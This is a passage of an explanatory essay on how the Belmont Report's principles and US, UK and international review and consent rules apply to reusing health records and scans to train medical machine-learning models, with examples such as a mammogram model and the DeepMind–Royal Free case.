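# The Belmont principles and the reuse of health data for machine learning

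## What the Belmont Report says and what reusing health data involves

The Belmont Report is a statement of research ethics that a US government commission published in 1979. It names three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Ethics committees, the independent bodies that review such research, still use these principles. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs).

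Much medical research now involves no volunteers and instead uses data that hospitals, laboratories and earlier studies already hold. Using health data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for is called secondary use, or reuse. One example is training machine-learning models, which are computer programs that use patterns from past cases to interpret scans or predict illness. The commission wrote the Belmont Report with other research in mind, prompted most immediately by a study in Alabama.

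### From Tuskegee to the Belmont conference

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute started a study of how syphilis progresses in Black men when it is left untreated. The study included 600 men, 399 with the disease and 201 without, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain the men's informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported it and an advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified".

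Congress held hearings in 1973 and passed the National Research Act in July 1974, by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House, according to Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* (2024). The Act set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and required it to identify the basic principles that should underlie biomedical and behavioural research on people. From then on, studies funded by the Department of Health, Education and Welfare also needed voluntary informed consent and review by an institutional review board (IRB), according to CDC's *Effects on Research*. The Commission had eleven members: three physicians, three lawyers, two ethicists, two behavioural scientists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women.

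The commissioners met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, which gave the report its name. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, describe how the list of principles shrank. Karen Lebacqz, a theologian, proposed seven. Two of these concerned the benefits that research brings to individuals and groups outside the study and the harm it may do them. Stephen Toulmin, the staff philosopher, suggested an eighth, the protection of the weak. Joseph Brady then reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice, and the commissioners came to read "freedom" as respect for persons. Toulmin and his successor, Tom Beauchamp, wanted that phrase to mean, fundamentally, respect for autonomy. The commissioners refused and kept the duty to protect people who cannot decide for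 themselves as part of the first principle.

The report is not law. The Commission asked the Department to adopt it whole, as a statement of policy, and made no specific recommendations for administrative action. Legal duties come from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that applies the principles to covered research. Scholars disagree about how much the regulation owes to the report. Rothstein and Wolf describe the review criteria in the 1991 version as incorporating the principles, whereas Nagai and colleagues conclude that the report did not shape the basic sections of the 1981 rules, which preceded the 1991 version. For a reviewer, then, compliance with the regulation does not establish whether a project honours the principles.

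### The boundary and the three principles

The Belmont Report begins by separating practice from research. HHS's official version, *Read the Belmont Report*, defines practice as interventions that are designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient and have a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, and thereby contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Any activity that contains an element of research should undergo review.

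The Commission arrived at this clear division between research and practice late. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, show that its consultant Robert Levine began in 1975 with the view that nobody could sort the activities of health professionals into two exclusive classes. Beauchamp, who had worked on the report, and Saghai call the eventual separation a politically astute compromise. Several commissioners worried about untested treatments in ordinary care, but Congress had given them no authority over medical practice. Reusing a health record crosses the boundary they drew, because a doctor writes the record to treat a patient and an analyst reads it years later for research. The patient does nothing new for the research and may never find out about it.

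Respect for persons requires acknowledging the autonomy of people who can deliberate and choose, and protecting people whose autonomy is diminished, for example by immaturity or illness. The Commission described disrespect as repudiating a person's considered judgments, denying them the freedom to act on those judgments, or withholding information they need, "when there are no compelling reasons to do so". That last condition matters a lot when research uses records, because people who defend using them without asking usually argue that a compelling reason exists.

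The Commission treats beneficence as an obligation that goes beyond kindness, with two rules: do not harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. These rules can conflict. The physiologist Claude Bernard held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but finding out what is harmful may itself expose people to risk. The Commission did not resolve this conflict in general, but it said that the obligation falls on society as well as on investigators, since members of the larger society must recognize the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge.

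Justice asks who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens. The Commission listed five widely accepted formulas for a just distribution:

- to each person an equal share
- to each person according to individual need
- to each person according to individual effort
- to each person according to societal contribution
- to each person according to merit

The Commission did not choose among the principles for distributing benefits and burdens, such as need and contribution, which give different answers. Suppose a public hospital's records are used to build a model for detecting kidney disease. Distributing by need would send the model first to the districts with the most kidney disease, while distributing by contribution would favour the patients of the hospital that supplied the records, who may live elsewhere. The Commission drew firmer conclusions from history.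 In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor ward patients carried most of the burden of research while private patients received most of the improved care, and the Tuskegee syphilis study used disadvantaged rural Black men to research a disease by no means confined to them. The Commission concluded that when public money pays for research, justice demands that the resulting treatments not go only to those who can afford them, and that the research not unduly involve groups unlikely to benefit. Lau (2024), in *Commemorating the 50th Anniversary of the National Research Act*, reports that one commissioner, Patricia King, regretted the missed opportunity to examine justice more thoroughly.

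### How the Commission applied them

Each principle has a matching application. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, whose three elements are information, comprehension and voluntariness. Subjects should learn the procedures, purposes, risks and anticipated benefits, and be able to ask questions and withdraw at any time. The Commission proposed judging how much to disclose by the standard of "the reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their care and decides whether to help further knowledge anyway. Investigators may withhold some information only if the research requires it, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing subjects where appropriate and sharing the results with them. The Commission warned against confusing cases where disclosure would destroy the research with cases where it would merely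 inconvenience the investigator.

The assessment of risks and benefits follows from the principle of beneficence. The Commission wanted reviewers to separate the probability of a harm from its magnitude, because the word "risk" mixes the two. It counted legal, social and economic harms alongside physical and psychological ones. Reviewers should first ask whether the presuppositions of the research are valid, then how likely and how grave the harms are, and whether the study needs human subjects. Harms and benefits to the immediate subject normally carry special weight, but other people's interests may sometimes be enough by themselves to justify the risks, so long as the subjects' rights are protected. Most reuse of health data has to be justified by other people's interests, since the patients whose records are used seldom benefit directly.

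Justice applies to the selection of subjects at two levels. Individual justice forbids researchers to reserve promising studies for favoured patients and risky ones for "undesirable" people. Social justice concerns whole classes of people. Injustice can arise at this level even when every researcher and every IRB behaves fairly, because biases already present in society shape who ends up in research. The Commission told reviewers to check whether investigators were choosing a group simply because it was easily available. Data reuse looks odd by this standard, because easy availability is the reason for doing it.

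The Belmont Report states that its principles "cannot always be applied so as to resolve beyond dispute particular ethical problems." They provide a framework for analysis but no ranking for cases where they conflict. In a footnote, the Commission declined to make any policy determination about social experimentation "at this time" because the problems it raises may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research. The Commission left the matter to a successor body.

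That footnote is best read narrowly. In a background paper in the second volume of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Belmont Report*, Donald Campbell and Joe Shelby Cecil defined social experimentation as experiments in social settings that evaluate governmental or other social interventions. Analysing old hospital records does not meet this definition, though trying out a finished model across a whole health service comes close. Campbell and Cecil covered the reuse of data in a separate entry, on "reanalysis" by outsiders for purposes other than those the respondents had originally understood. Their examples of administrative records included days in hospital and cases of hepatitis.

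So the Commission had material on secondary use, including a fair account of its dangers. Campbell and Cecil thought physical risk would be rare and misuse of the data a more frequent danger. A prosecutor might subpoena the files, for example, or someone might use them for gossip or blackmail. They feared even more that clumsy privacy rules would needlessly block valuable research. They proposed that investigators in low-risk fields swear a detailed affidavit and start work at once, with the board perhaps fully reviewing a random tenth of these projects. The Belmont Report did not address any of these points.

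### What the data hold and how a model learns from them

An electronic health record documents a person's care over time. Part of it is structured data, such as diagnosis codes, dated laboratory values, prescriptions, blood pressure readings and admissions. Much of the rest is free text, such as a nurse's note or a discharge letter, and may mention a divorce, a drinking problem or a daughter's name. Clinicians and billing staff write all this for their own purposes, which affect what the record contains. For example, a missing test result may mean only that no doctor saw a reason to order the test.

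A scan archive stores medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, usually with a radiologist's report and a file header that gives the patient's name, the date and the machine. A biobank keeps physical samples (blood, tissue, extracted DNA) and often links them to genetic sequences, questionnaires and health records. Many biobanks recruit donors who sign a consent form, so these donors have agreed to at least some use of their samples. Patients whose scans are in a hospital archive generally came because they were ill, not to contribute data.

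Suppose a hospital network wants a model that finds breast cancer on mammograms. Its analysts pull 200,000 old mammograms from the archive and label each one 1 if a biopsy confirmed cancer within the following year, or 0 if no cancer was found. The labels come from the health record, so projects like this need images linked to records. The analysts then split the data by patient into a large training group and a smaller test group, because having images of the same woman in both groups would make the test too easy.

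The model is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each scan it produces a probability *p* that cancer is present, which a loss function then scores. A common loss function is −ln *p* when cancer is present and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not. When cancer is present, the loss is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. Software calculates how to change each parameter slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of scans, makes those changes, and repeats the process with further batches many thousands of times.

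The analysts then test the model on data from the patients they held back. They measure the share of cancers it flags (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy women it clears (its specificity). A careful team repeats the test at another hospital, because the parameters may have fitted some quirk of the first one, such as a mark that one scanner prints on its images. The deployed model contains the parameters, not a copy of the records, although it can retain traces of individual records.

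Developers first train some models without labels, using whole archives to teach them to predict the next entry in a record or a hidden part of an image. They later adapt these models to many different tasks, so even the people doing the initial training may not know what the model will be used for.

### An investigator, a volunteer and a database

The Commission's account of consent assumes a meeting in which someone explains the research and the other person can ask questions before agreeing or refusing. A team working with ten million records does not meet the patients, many of whom will have moved or died. The clinic that took the blood or made the scan, perhaps fifteen years earlier, could not have described the project because nobody had thought of it yet. If a patient withdraws, the hospital can delete their row from the database, but the parameters that a model learned partly from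 that row stay the same unless somebody retrains it.

Some researchers and companies have concluded that informed consent is unworkable with data on this scale. Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016), in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry*, think they give up too quickly. In 1953 the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health required an oral explanation and a note on the patient's chart, and a signature only for an "unusual hazard". Federal policy did not spell out what subjects must be told until 1971. Consent has kept changing with the research it regulates, so it could change again. That seems right as history, but it leaves open what form of consent would be adequate for people whom researchers will never meet.

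*The Evolving Ethics of Medical Data Stewardship* (2025) argues that the old principles remain relevant, but that traditional privacy measures now risk obstructing innovation and limiting fair access to care, which would work against the principles they were meant to serve. Campbell and Cecil had a similar fear in the 1970s. The Commission gave this concern support in its own text when it asked reviewers to consider the loss of substantial benefits from research as well as harm to subjects. Whether privacy measures do that much harm in a given project is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the principles alone.

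A cancer model will be used on patients who contributed no data to it, and if it works badly for some of them, they will suffer the effects of its errors. *Beyond the Individual* (2025), a study of research on online communities, argues that the Belmont principles protect individual subjects well but were not designed for outsiders whom research may harm. This reading is slightly too strong, because the Commission did say that risks may fall on families and on society at large. But consent and the selection of subjects, two of the report's three applications, concern only people inside the study. Some researchers add a principle to address this gap. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), which reuses survey data to predict how people's lives turn out, includes an assessment against the three Belmont principles and a fourth, respect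 for law and public interest, which covers effects on society beyond the participants.

Reuse also makes it unclear whether the people in the data still count as research subjects, a question that would hardly have come up at Tuskegee. The answer depends largely on how easily someone could identify them. For example, a hospital record might contain a patient's name, patient number, date of birth, rare muscle disease and a scan from last March. Removing the name and number makes the record de-identified, meaning that it no longer contains direct identifiers, but a neighbour who knows about the disease might still recognise the patient.

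If the hospital instead replaces the name and number with a random code and keeps a locked table that matches codes to patients, the data are pseudonymised. Researchers often want this because they can then add later scans to the right patient's record. European and UK law still treats such data as personal, at least when held by someone who can access the table. Data are anonymised only when nobody can reasonably identify any person from them. Counts of patients by disease and region may meet this standard if very small groups are left out. A record that includes a rare disease and an exact date probably does not, even if the file is labelled anonymised.

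## Deciding whether a project needs ethical review

In the United States, a project may never go before an ethics committee if the people in its dataset don't count as research subjects. A hospital or university research office has to decide whether the work is research, whether the Common Rule covers it, whether it involves a human subject, and whether an exemption applies. A project to train a model on old mammograms can be excluded from review at any of these steps, depending on who runs it and how they get the scans.

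| Version of the mammogram project | Why the Common Rule does not require full review | What may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital builds a model for its own screening clinic | The hospital classes the work as quality improvement, not research | Health privacy law |
| A company trains a model on scans it bought with its own money | No federal agency conducts or supports the work | Food and Drug Administration rules, if a study supports a product application |
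| A university team with a federal grant receives scans without identifiers | There is no human subject | Conditions set by the hospital that supplies the scans |
| A hospital team with a federal grant uses identifiable records | The secondary research exemption applies | Patient authorisation, or a waiver from a committee |

### The US test, step by step

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a phrase the Belmont Report also uses. Training a model on 200,000 mammograms is systematic, but a hospital that only wants to speed up its own clinic can call the work quality improvement, meaning an effort to make one service run better. US health privacy law makes this route easy, because the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals share identifiable records without consent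 for treatment, payment and operations (Tom, Keane and colleagues, 2020, *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology*).

The classification depends on what the analysts intend at the start, and their intentions may change. If the model works well, the hospital may license it to others two years later, long after training has finished. Some developers also don't think of their work as research. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, gave an example at a workshop run by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the Common Rule. In her scenario, recorded in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), investigators feed old de-identified data into a tool that predicts how much people eat while watching television. She considered this a systematic investigation, but expected the investigators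 to say they were "simply trying to train their algorithm".

The next step is to check whether federal rules cover the project. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies meant to support an application to market a medical product. Federal law does not require ethics review for work outside both sets of rules. HIPAA does not fill this gap, as Parasidis, Pike and McGraw (2019) show in *A Belmont Report for Health Data*. It does not require ethics review, does not reach most health apps, life insurers or search engines, and places no limits on de-identified data, whoever holds them. For example, HIPAA did not forbid Facebook's 2018 effort to buy de-identified patient records and match them with its own identifiable user data to create health profiles of its users.

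A project that is both research and covered needs review only if it involves a human subject. The Common Rule counts a living person as a subject if an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them. Training a model on stored scans involves no interaction, so whether the patients count as subjects depends on whether the scans are identifiable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), information is identifiable if the researcher may "readily" ascertain whose it is. Even a genome sequence is not identifiable under this definition once someone has removed the name, address and other accompanying identifiers.

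The decision depends on whether the investigator can easily find out who the patients are, even if a determined stranger might be able to. If a hospital supplies coded scans and keeps the key, a US research office will often conclude that the project has no human subjects.

Whether a project needs review can also depend on who removes the names. In another of Jenkins's scenarios, the research team starts with identifiable records and removes the identifiers before feeding the records to the model. The team has used identifiable private information, but might argue that its study is not "about" any person. Jenkins suspected that IRBs decide such cases inconsistently. Benjamin Silverman, the senior IRB chair at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told the same workshop that data lie on a continuum between identifiable and not identifiable, and that AI studies tend to fall somewhere in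 the middle. The Common Rule addresses this problem by requiring regulators to re-examine the definition of identifiability every four years.

The projects that remain use identifiable information about living people, and many of them are exempt. A project qualifies for the secondary research exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), if it meets any one of its conditions. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* lists these conditions. The first covers publicly available information. The second covers information that investigators record in a form that does not readily reveal identities, provided they do not contact the subjects and will not re-identify them. Another covers identifiable health information whose use HIPAA already regulates.

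The HIPAA condition matters most for hospital records. SACHRP, the committee that advised the health secretary on protecting research subjects, explained in its recommendations that research meeting this condition needs neither IRB review nor informed consent under the Common Rule. The purpose was to avoid regulating the same project twice. But HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorisation for research unless an IRB or a privacy board waives it, so an exempt project may still go to the same IRB for a waiver. The IRB would then be deciding a privacy question, and HIPAA does not require it to consider whom the model will serve.

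The text of the Common Rule has not changed recently. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the version that institutions have had to follow since January 2019. The Service listed as an open issue whether the rule should apply to research that uses people's identifiable information to develop AI, and whether it protects those people well enough.

The bodies that might have answered this question have lost people and funding. The health department closed its advisory committee, which had existed since 2003, on March 31, 2025 (HHS, *SACHRP Committee*). The committee's recent work included guidance on AI in research with human subjects (Holland & Knight, 2025). The government then dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, effective July 18, 2025. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a staff member to study provisions of the revised Common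 Rule, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). The office's newsletter for April and May 2026 announced training courses and a shorter registration form, but had no news about AI or reused data (HHS, 2026). NIH (2025) proposed requirements for which research data should be available only through controlled access, but these would change the agency's data-sharing policies, not the Common Rule.

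### Where the Belmont Report goes further

The Commission's rule was that any project with an element of research should be reviewed, with no exception for privately funded research or for records without names. Tom and colleagues write that under the Belmont Report, using data without identifying information no longer counts as human subjects research, but this exclusion comes from the regulation, not the report.

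Defenders of the regulation can fairly reply that the Commission wanted review "for the protection of human subjects", and that there may be nobody to protect if nobody can tell whose scan is whose. Committees also have limited time, and reviewing projects that use anonymous scans leaves less of it for drug trials. This reply is convincing as long as the scans really are anonymous and the only people at risk are the people in them, but it doesn't address possible harm to the women who will be examined using the finished model.

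Those women get little attention even in a full review. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a committee must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the anticipated benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. However, it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks. The Belmont Report, by contrast, includes risks to society.

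Read literally, the clause lets a committee count a study's future benefits but not its future harms. If a mammogram model would find more cancers overall but miss more of them in Black women, the committee may credit the study with the importance of a better cancer test for future patients. It may not count the cancers the model will miss, because those harms come from applying the knowledge later. Silverman drew the same conclusion at the OHRP workshop, reasoning that bias in a dataset affects people in the future rather than directly affecting the people whose data it contains, and that the regulations exclude future risks from IRB review.

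The clause sensibly prevents committee members from blocking a study because they dislike the policies its findings might support. Few members have any special skill in predicting how findings will be used. Eric Mah, who has run IRB offices at several University of California campuses, described two schools of thought among IRBs. Some believe they should make each study as good as it can be, and others call that overreach. A committee in the first camp has some room even under the present rule, because it must also check that the research design is sound. It can ask whether 200,000 scans that come mostly from white women can support a claim about all women, which tests the study's validity and also protects future patients.

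### DeepMind and the Royal Free

A British case shows why it matters whether a project is called care or research. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula and involved no machine learning, but the issues in the dispute over it apply equally to projects that do.

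The trust and DeepMind did not ask patients for permission. They relied on implied consent, which covers a patient's own care. It allows a family doctor, for example, to send test results to a kidney specialist without a form, because any patient would expect it. Their best defence is that Streams was a tool for care. Kidney injury can affect almost anyone in hospital, and an alert is more useful if the patient's history is already there when the result arrives. But the trust handed over the records while DeepMind was still testing the app, and many of the 1.6 million people would never need it.

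Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the confidentiality of patient data in England, wrote to the trust in February 2017. In her view, the purpose of the transfer had been to test the app, which was not direct care, so implied consent was the wrong legal basis. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough, patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, and the regulator was not satisfied that the tests needed so many records. The regulator did not fine the trust, and the hospital kept using the app, but the trust had to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for future tests, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit.

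The regulator was applying data protection law, so its finding did not settle whether the tests were research that needed an ethics committee's approval. No committee had approved them, according to the World Health Organization's report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). Under the Belmont definitions, it seems fairly clear that the tests were research needing approval, because running an untried system on a whole hospital's records to find out whether it works goes beyond practice and has at least an element of research. An American hospital might still have avoided an IRB by calling the tests quality improvement.

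WHO suggests that both sides in the episode may have been willing to avoid review while the rules were unclear. A more charitable but more worrying reading is that they sincerely believed they were improving care. People who believe this have no reason to look for a research committee, so a system that relies on them to recognise their own work as research will miss honest projects as well as evasive ones.

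By contrast, everyone involved in DeepMind's project with Moorfields Eye Hospital, also in London, called it research from the start, which made safeguards easier to adopt. The partners wanted a model that would sort patients with diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina, by urgency. Tom and colleagues, one of whom led the hospital's side of the project, report that the hospital de-identified the scans and that the contract prohibited linking them to other data or trying to re-identify anyone. The partners also talked to eye charities and the NHS Health Research Authority early on, and told patients how to opt out. This is an insider's account, but the steps are specific enough for outsiders to check.

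### Other countries and WHO's diagnosis

The same machine learning project may need ethical review in one country but not in another. WHO reports that the Indian Council of Medical Research requires review when researchers use health datasets or reuse medical records. Switzerland's Human Research Act and the European Union's research ethics legislation do not require it for anonymised data. They also do not require it for data reused under broad consent (agreement to unspecified future research) if a committee has already approved that reuse. In the United Kingdom, research on anonymised health data needs no ethics approval if an agreement covers the use.

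India's approach has the advantage that somebody independent looks at a project before anyone decides that it is harmless, but it creates far more work. The European approach saves that work but depends heavily on whether the data count as "anonymised". WHO notes that some jurisdictions have never defined the threshold for anonymisation and that committees may be unable to judge whether a dataset meets it. Data protection law fills part of the gap in Europe, because pseudonymised records remain regulated. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes exceptions for scientific research and, as WHO points out, does not distinguish between a university's research and a company's.

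WHO thinks the present review system suits AI research poorly even where review is compulsory, partly because of timing. Committees examine a protocol before the work begins, whereas bias in a model, or a new use for an old dataset, often appears late in a project. Committees are supposed to keep checking while a study runs, but many lack the resources and neglect to do so. A finding can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months, so a problem the committee missed can soon reach patients.

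It can also be unclear who should review a project that combines records from six countries and has no physical site in any of them. The six countries' committees may give conflicting instructions, or each may assume that another is responsible. WHO also describes volunteer committees that have too many studies to read and too little training in data science, and can end up checking only that formal requirements are met. Companies may not apply to these committees, either to protect their intellectual property or because the work does not legally count as research on humans. Some use internal or for-profit committees instead, which WHO calls a potentially poor substitute.

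Some evidence suggests that AI researchers are not in the habit of seeking ethical review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that involved collecting new data from people, 25.8% reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). Some of the other teams may have had a review and not mentioned it. Reporting is unlikely to be better for reused data, because the need for review is harder to see with old records than in studies that deal directly with participants.

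WHO does not prescribe which projects committees should review. One option it discusses is to sort projects by risk, as the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does for AI systems, and have committees scrutinise the high-risk projects. Low-risk projects might still get a faster check, because a badly designed study wastes money and can mislead other researchers even if it harms no one whose data it uses.

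### Proposals to widen review

Parasidis and colleagues propose reviewing data projects whether or not they count as research on human subjects. Existing IRBs could do this, but they would need a much broader mandate and new expertise. Alternatively, companies and public bodies could set up data ethics review boards for projects that collect, analyse, share or sell health data. Members could include developers, analysts, ethicists and representatives of the people whose data is used. The boards would consider a project's effects on society, which US IRBs must currently leave out of the risks they weigh.

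The three authors acknowledge that a board that a company appoints and pays for may end up protecting the company, a problem they call capture and one that critics already see in IRBs. They suggest letting courts examine a board's findings and whether the organisation followed its reasonable recommendations. That would give the boards more power, though it might also make them cautious and slow. The authors admit that review costs money, but argue that it builds trust and so encourages data sharing. They offer no measurements of either effect. They also mention hospitals and data brokers that employ data ethics officers, but they knew of only a handful and of no study of how well they work.

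A group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a more modest proposal in 2024. NIST reports that the researchers want everyone who does research with human subjects, including companies, to apply the three Belmont principles. Kristen Greene, one of the researchers, said they were not asking for more regulation: "We're advocating thoughtfulness". This would cost little and could start immediately. But it would have the least effect on the companies that most need it, because a firm that gains from skipping review could keep doing so. The proposal also covers only research with human subjects, so a company could still argue that it doesn't apply to de-identified scans.

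Speakers at the 2024 OHRP workshop disagreed about how much more IRBs can take on. Mah warned of "mission creep" for boards that already have too much to do and may not understand the technology. Silverman thought IRBs clearly have a role but said they could not do the job alone. Reid Blackman, who advises companies on AI ethics, responded to industry complaints that review slows development by saying that dealing with ethical problems does take time and there is no point in pretending otherwise. Silverman suggested involving the IRB while researchers are still writing the protocol, because a board that first raises its concerns at the end of the process looks like an obstacle.

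Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, avoids the argument over what counts as research. Michael Pencina, its chief data scientist, told the workshop that an oversight committee covers every electronic algorithm that could affect patient care there, including those that an IRB might never see. The committee cannot give all of them equal attention, so it concentrates on those it considers high risk. It treats an algorithm that follows the accepted standard of care as low risk and one derived from data as high risk. It would therefore examine a trained mammogram model closely even if the hospital had called it quality improvement. The weakness of this arrangement is that it mainly protects the patients on whom doctors use the model. The people whose records went into the model also need someone to represent them, and a committee that controls access to the data is better placed to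 do that.

Stanford University has made funding from an AI grant programme conditional on completing an Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in a 2021 paper. Applicants had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines then worked through the statement with them. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, possible misuse and unrepresentative datasets. In surveys after the first year, all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

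The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for that second figure ran from 37% to 77%. The researchers also reported on themselves, and nobody measured whether their projects did less harm. But the results are evidence against the prediction that scientists would resent this kind of review. They also show that an institution can examine effects on society without waiting for Congress or the health department to change the Common Rule, at least for projects that depend on its funding.

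The hardest objection to answer is limited capacity, and its force depends on how much review each project needs. Suppose a university's research office turns away 300 data projects a year from ethical review because they do not involve human subjects. If each team filled in a two-page declaration and a trained officer spent 20 minutes reading it, the officer's screening would take 100 hours a year. The office could then send a random tenth of the projects to a full committee, much as Campbell and Cecil suggested for low-risk studies in the 1970s. Thirty extra reviews would be a real burden on volunteers, but they would give the university its first estimate of how often the screening misses something serious.

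## Choosing what permission the use needs

When a project does reach an ethics committee, the committee has to decide whether patients must consent to it, and in what form. The Belmont Report lists three elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. All three are harder to secure when nobody knows what the data will be used for.

Suppose a woman had a mammogram in 2012 and signed a form allowing research on her images. In 2026 the hospital wants to train a model on them. The form could not have told her about this project, so her consent fails the information element. Whether it meets the comprehension element is less clear. The Commission made investigators responsible for checking that subjects had understood, if necessary with an oral or written test (HHS). The woman might have passed a test on the sentence "researchers may use your scans in ways we cannot yet describe",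 but she would have understood only that the request was open-ended, without knowing what she was agreeing to.

A patient can consent voluntarily to the reuse of her health data, since nobody has to pressure her, but she makes no choice if the hospital never asks. If she finds a research form among her admission papers, she may assume that her care depends on signing it, and the Commission counted a threat to withdraw health services as undue influence.

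The "reasonable volunteer" standard is still useful when future uses are unknown. The Commission considered two weaker standards, what professionals usually tell people and what a reasonable patient would want to know about her own care. It thought both inadequate, because a volunteer takes on risks she doesn't need to take and may want to know more than a patient would. A reasonable volunteer sharing a mammogram would probably ask who can use it, whether a company might profit, who approves each project and whether she can withdraw later. The hospital could have answered all of these questions in 2012, but its answers would have had to stay true for fourteen years.

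General-purpose models make it harder to decide what permission a use needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it a particularly difficult question whether consent to one research project allows the data to go into a general scientific model with unforeseen uses. If the consent form named one project, the natural answer is no. If it described a range of research, the answer depends on whether someone reading the form would have expected that range to include a model with such open-ended uses.

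### From specific consent to opt-out

With specific consent, the hospital writes to each woman, describes the breast cancer model and uses only the scans of those who sign. This is closest to what the Commission had in mind, and it works well for a few hundred patients whom a clinic still sees, but badly for old archives. *TWICE* (2026) mentions CoMET, a model trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 health systems. At one dollar a letter, writing to them all would cost $118 million, and the developers would have to ask again for the next project.

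Broad consent replaces these repeated requests with one. The revised Common Rule recognises it. The form must describe the types of research, the information involved, who might receive it and how long they may keep it, and must warn people that they may not hear about particular studies. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers on similar terms between 2006 and 2010. Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. The best answer is that the volunteer agrees to a way of making decisions, much as someone who appoints a trustee lets the trustee choose the investments. The strength of this answer depends on how well the committee makes those decisions.

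American hospitals also have a practical reason not to ask for broad consent. If a patient refuses it, an IRB may not later waive consent for research on her identifiable data. A hospital that asks therefore has to record every refusal and honour it indefinitely, while a hospital that never asks can request a waiver covering everyone. The rule is meant to protect patients who refuse, but it discourages hospitals from asking. The protection also ends once the identifiers are removed, because the research then no longer counts as research on human subjects.

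Dynamic consent is meant to give people the information when it becomes available. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) describes digital platforms where participants can see new studies, choose among them and change their minds. The CHRIS population study in South Tyrol, Italy, has used the approach with more than 13,000 people. It works better for groups who expect to stay in touch with researchers, such as people with a rare disease, than for a hospital archive. The hospital may have no email address for a patient who last came in 2012, and older and poorer patients are less likely to use the platform.

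The network also has to decide what to do when patients don't answer. If it starts 200 projects a year, it would send each patient about four requests a week, and most patients would soon ignore them. The system is effectively opt-in if the platform treats silence as refusal, and opt-out if it treats silence as agreement.

In an opt-out system, the hospital announces the use and includes everyone who does not object. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes international research ethics guidelines with WHO, accepts this for routine clinical data if patients know that the arrangement exists, get enough information, are told that they can withdraw their data, and have a genuine possibility of objecting. CIOMS considers an opt-out unsuitable in some cases, such as research that carries more than minimal risk.

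An opt-out keeps nearly everyone in the dataset while letting people who care strongly leave. But silence is poor evidence of agreement. A woman who read the notice and didn't mind can't be told apart from one who never received it, so the ethical value of an opt-out depends largely on how many people the notice reached.

### Waiver

A waiver lets researchers use identifiable data without asking for consent. The Common Rule and CIOMS's Guideline 12, both in versions from the mid-2010s, set overlapping conditions for granting one.

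| Matter for the committee | Common Rule, 45 CFR 46.116(f) | CIOMS Guideline 12 (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No more than minimal risk to the subjects | No more than minimal risk to participants or to the group they belong to |
| Need for the waiver | Researchers could not practicably do the work without it | The work would not be feasible or practicable without it |
| Value of the research | No separate condition | The research has important social value |
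| Identifiable data | Researchers could not practicably use data without identifiers | No separate condition for a waiver |
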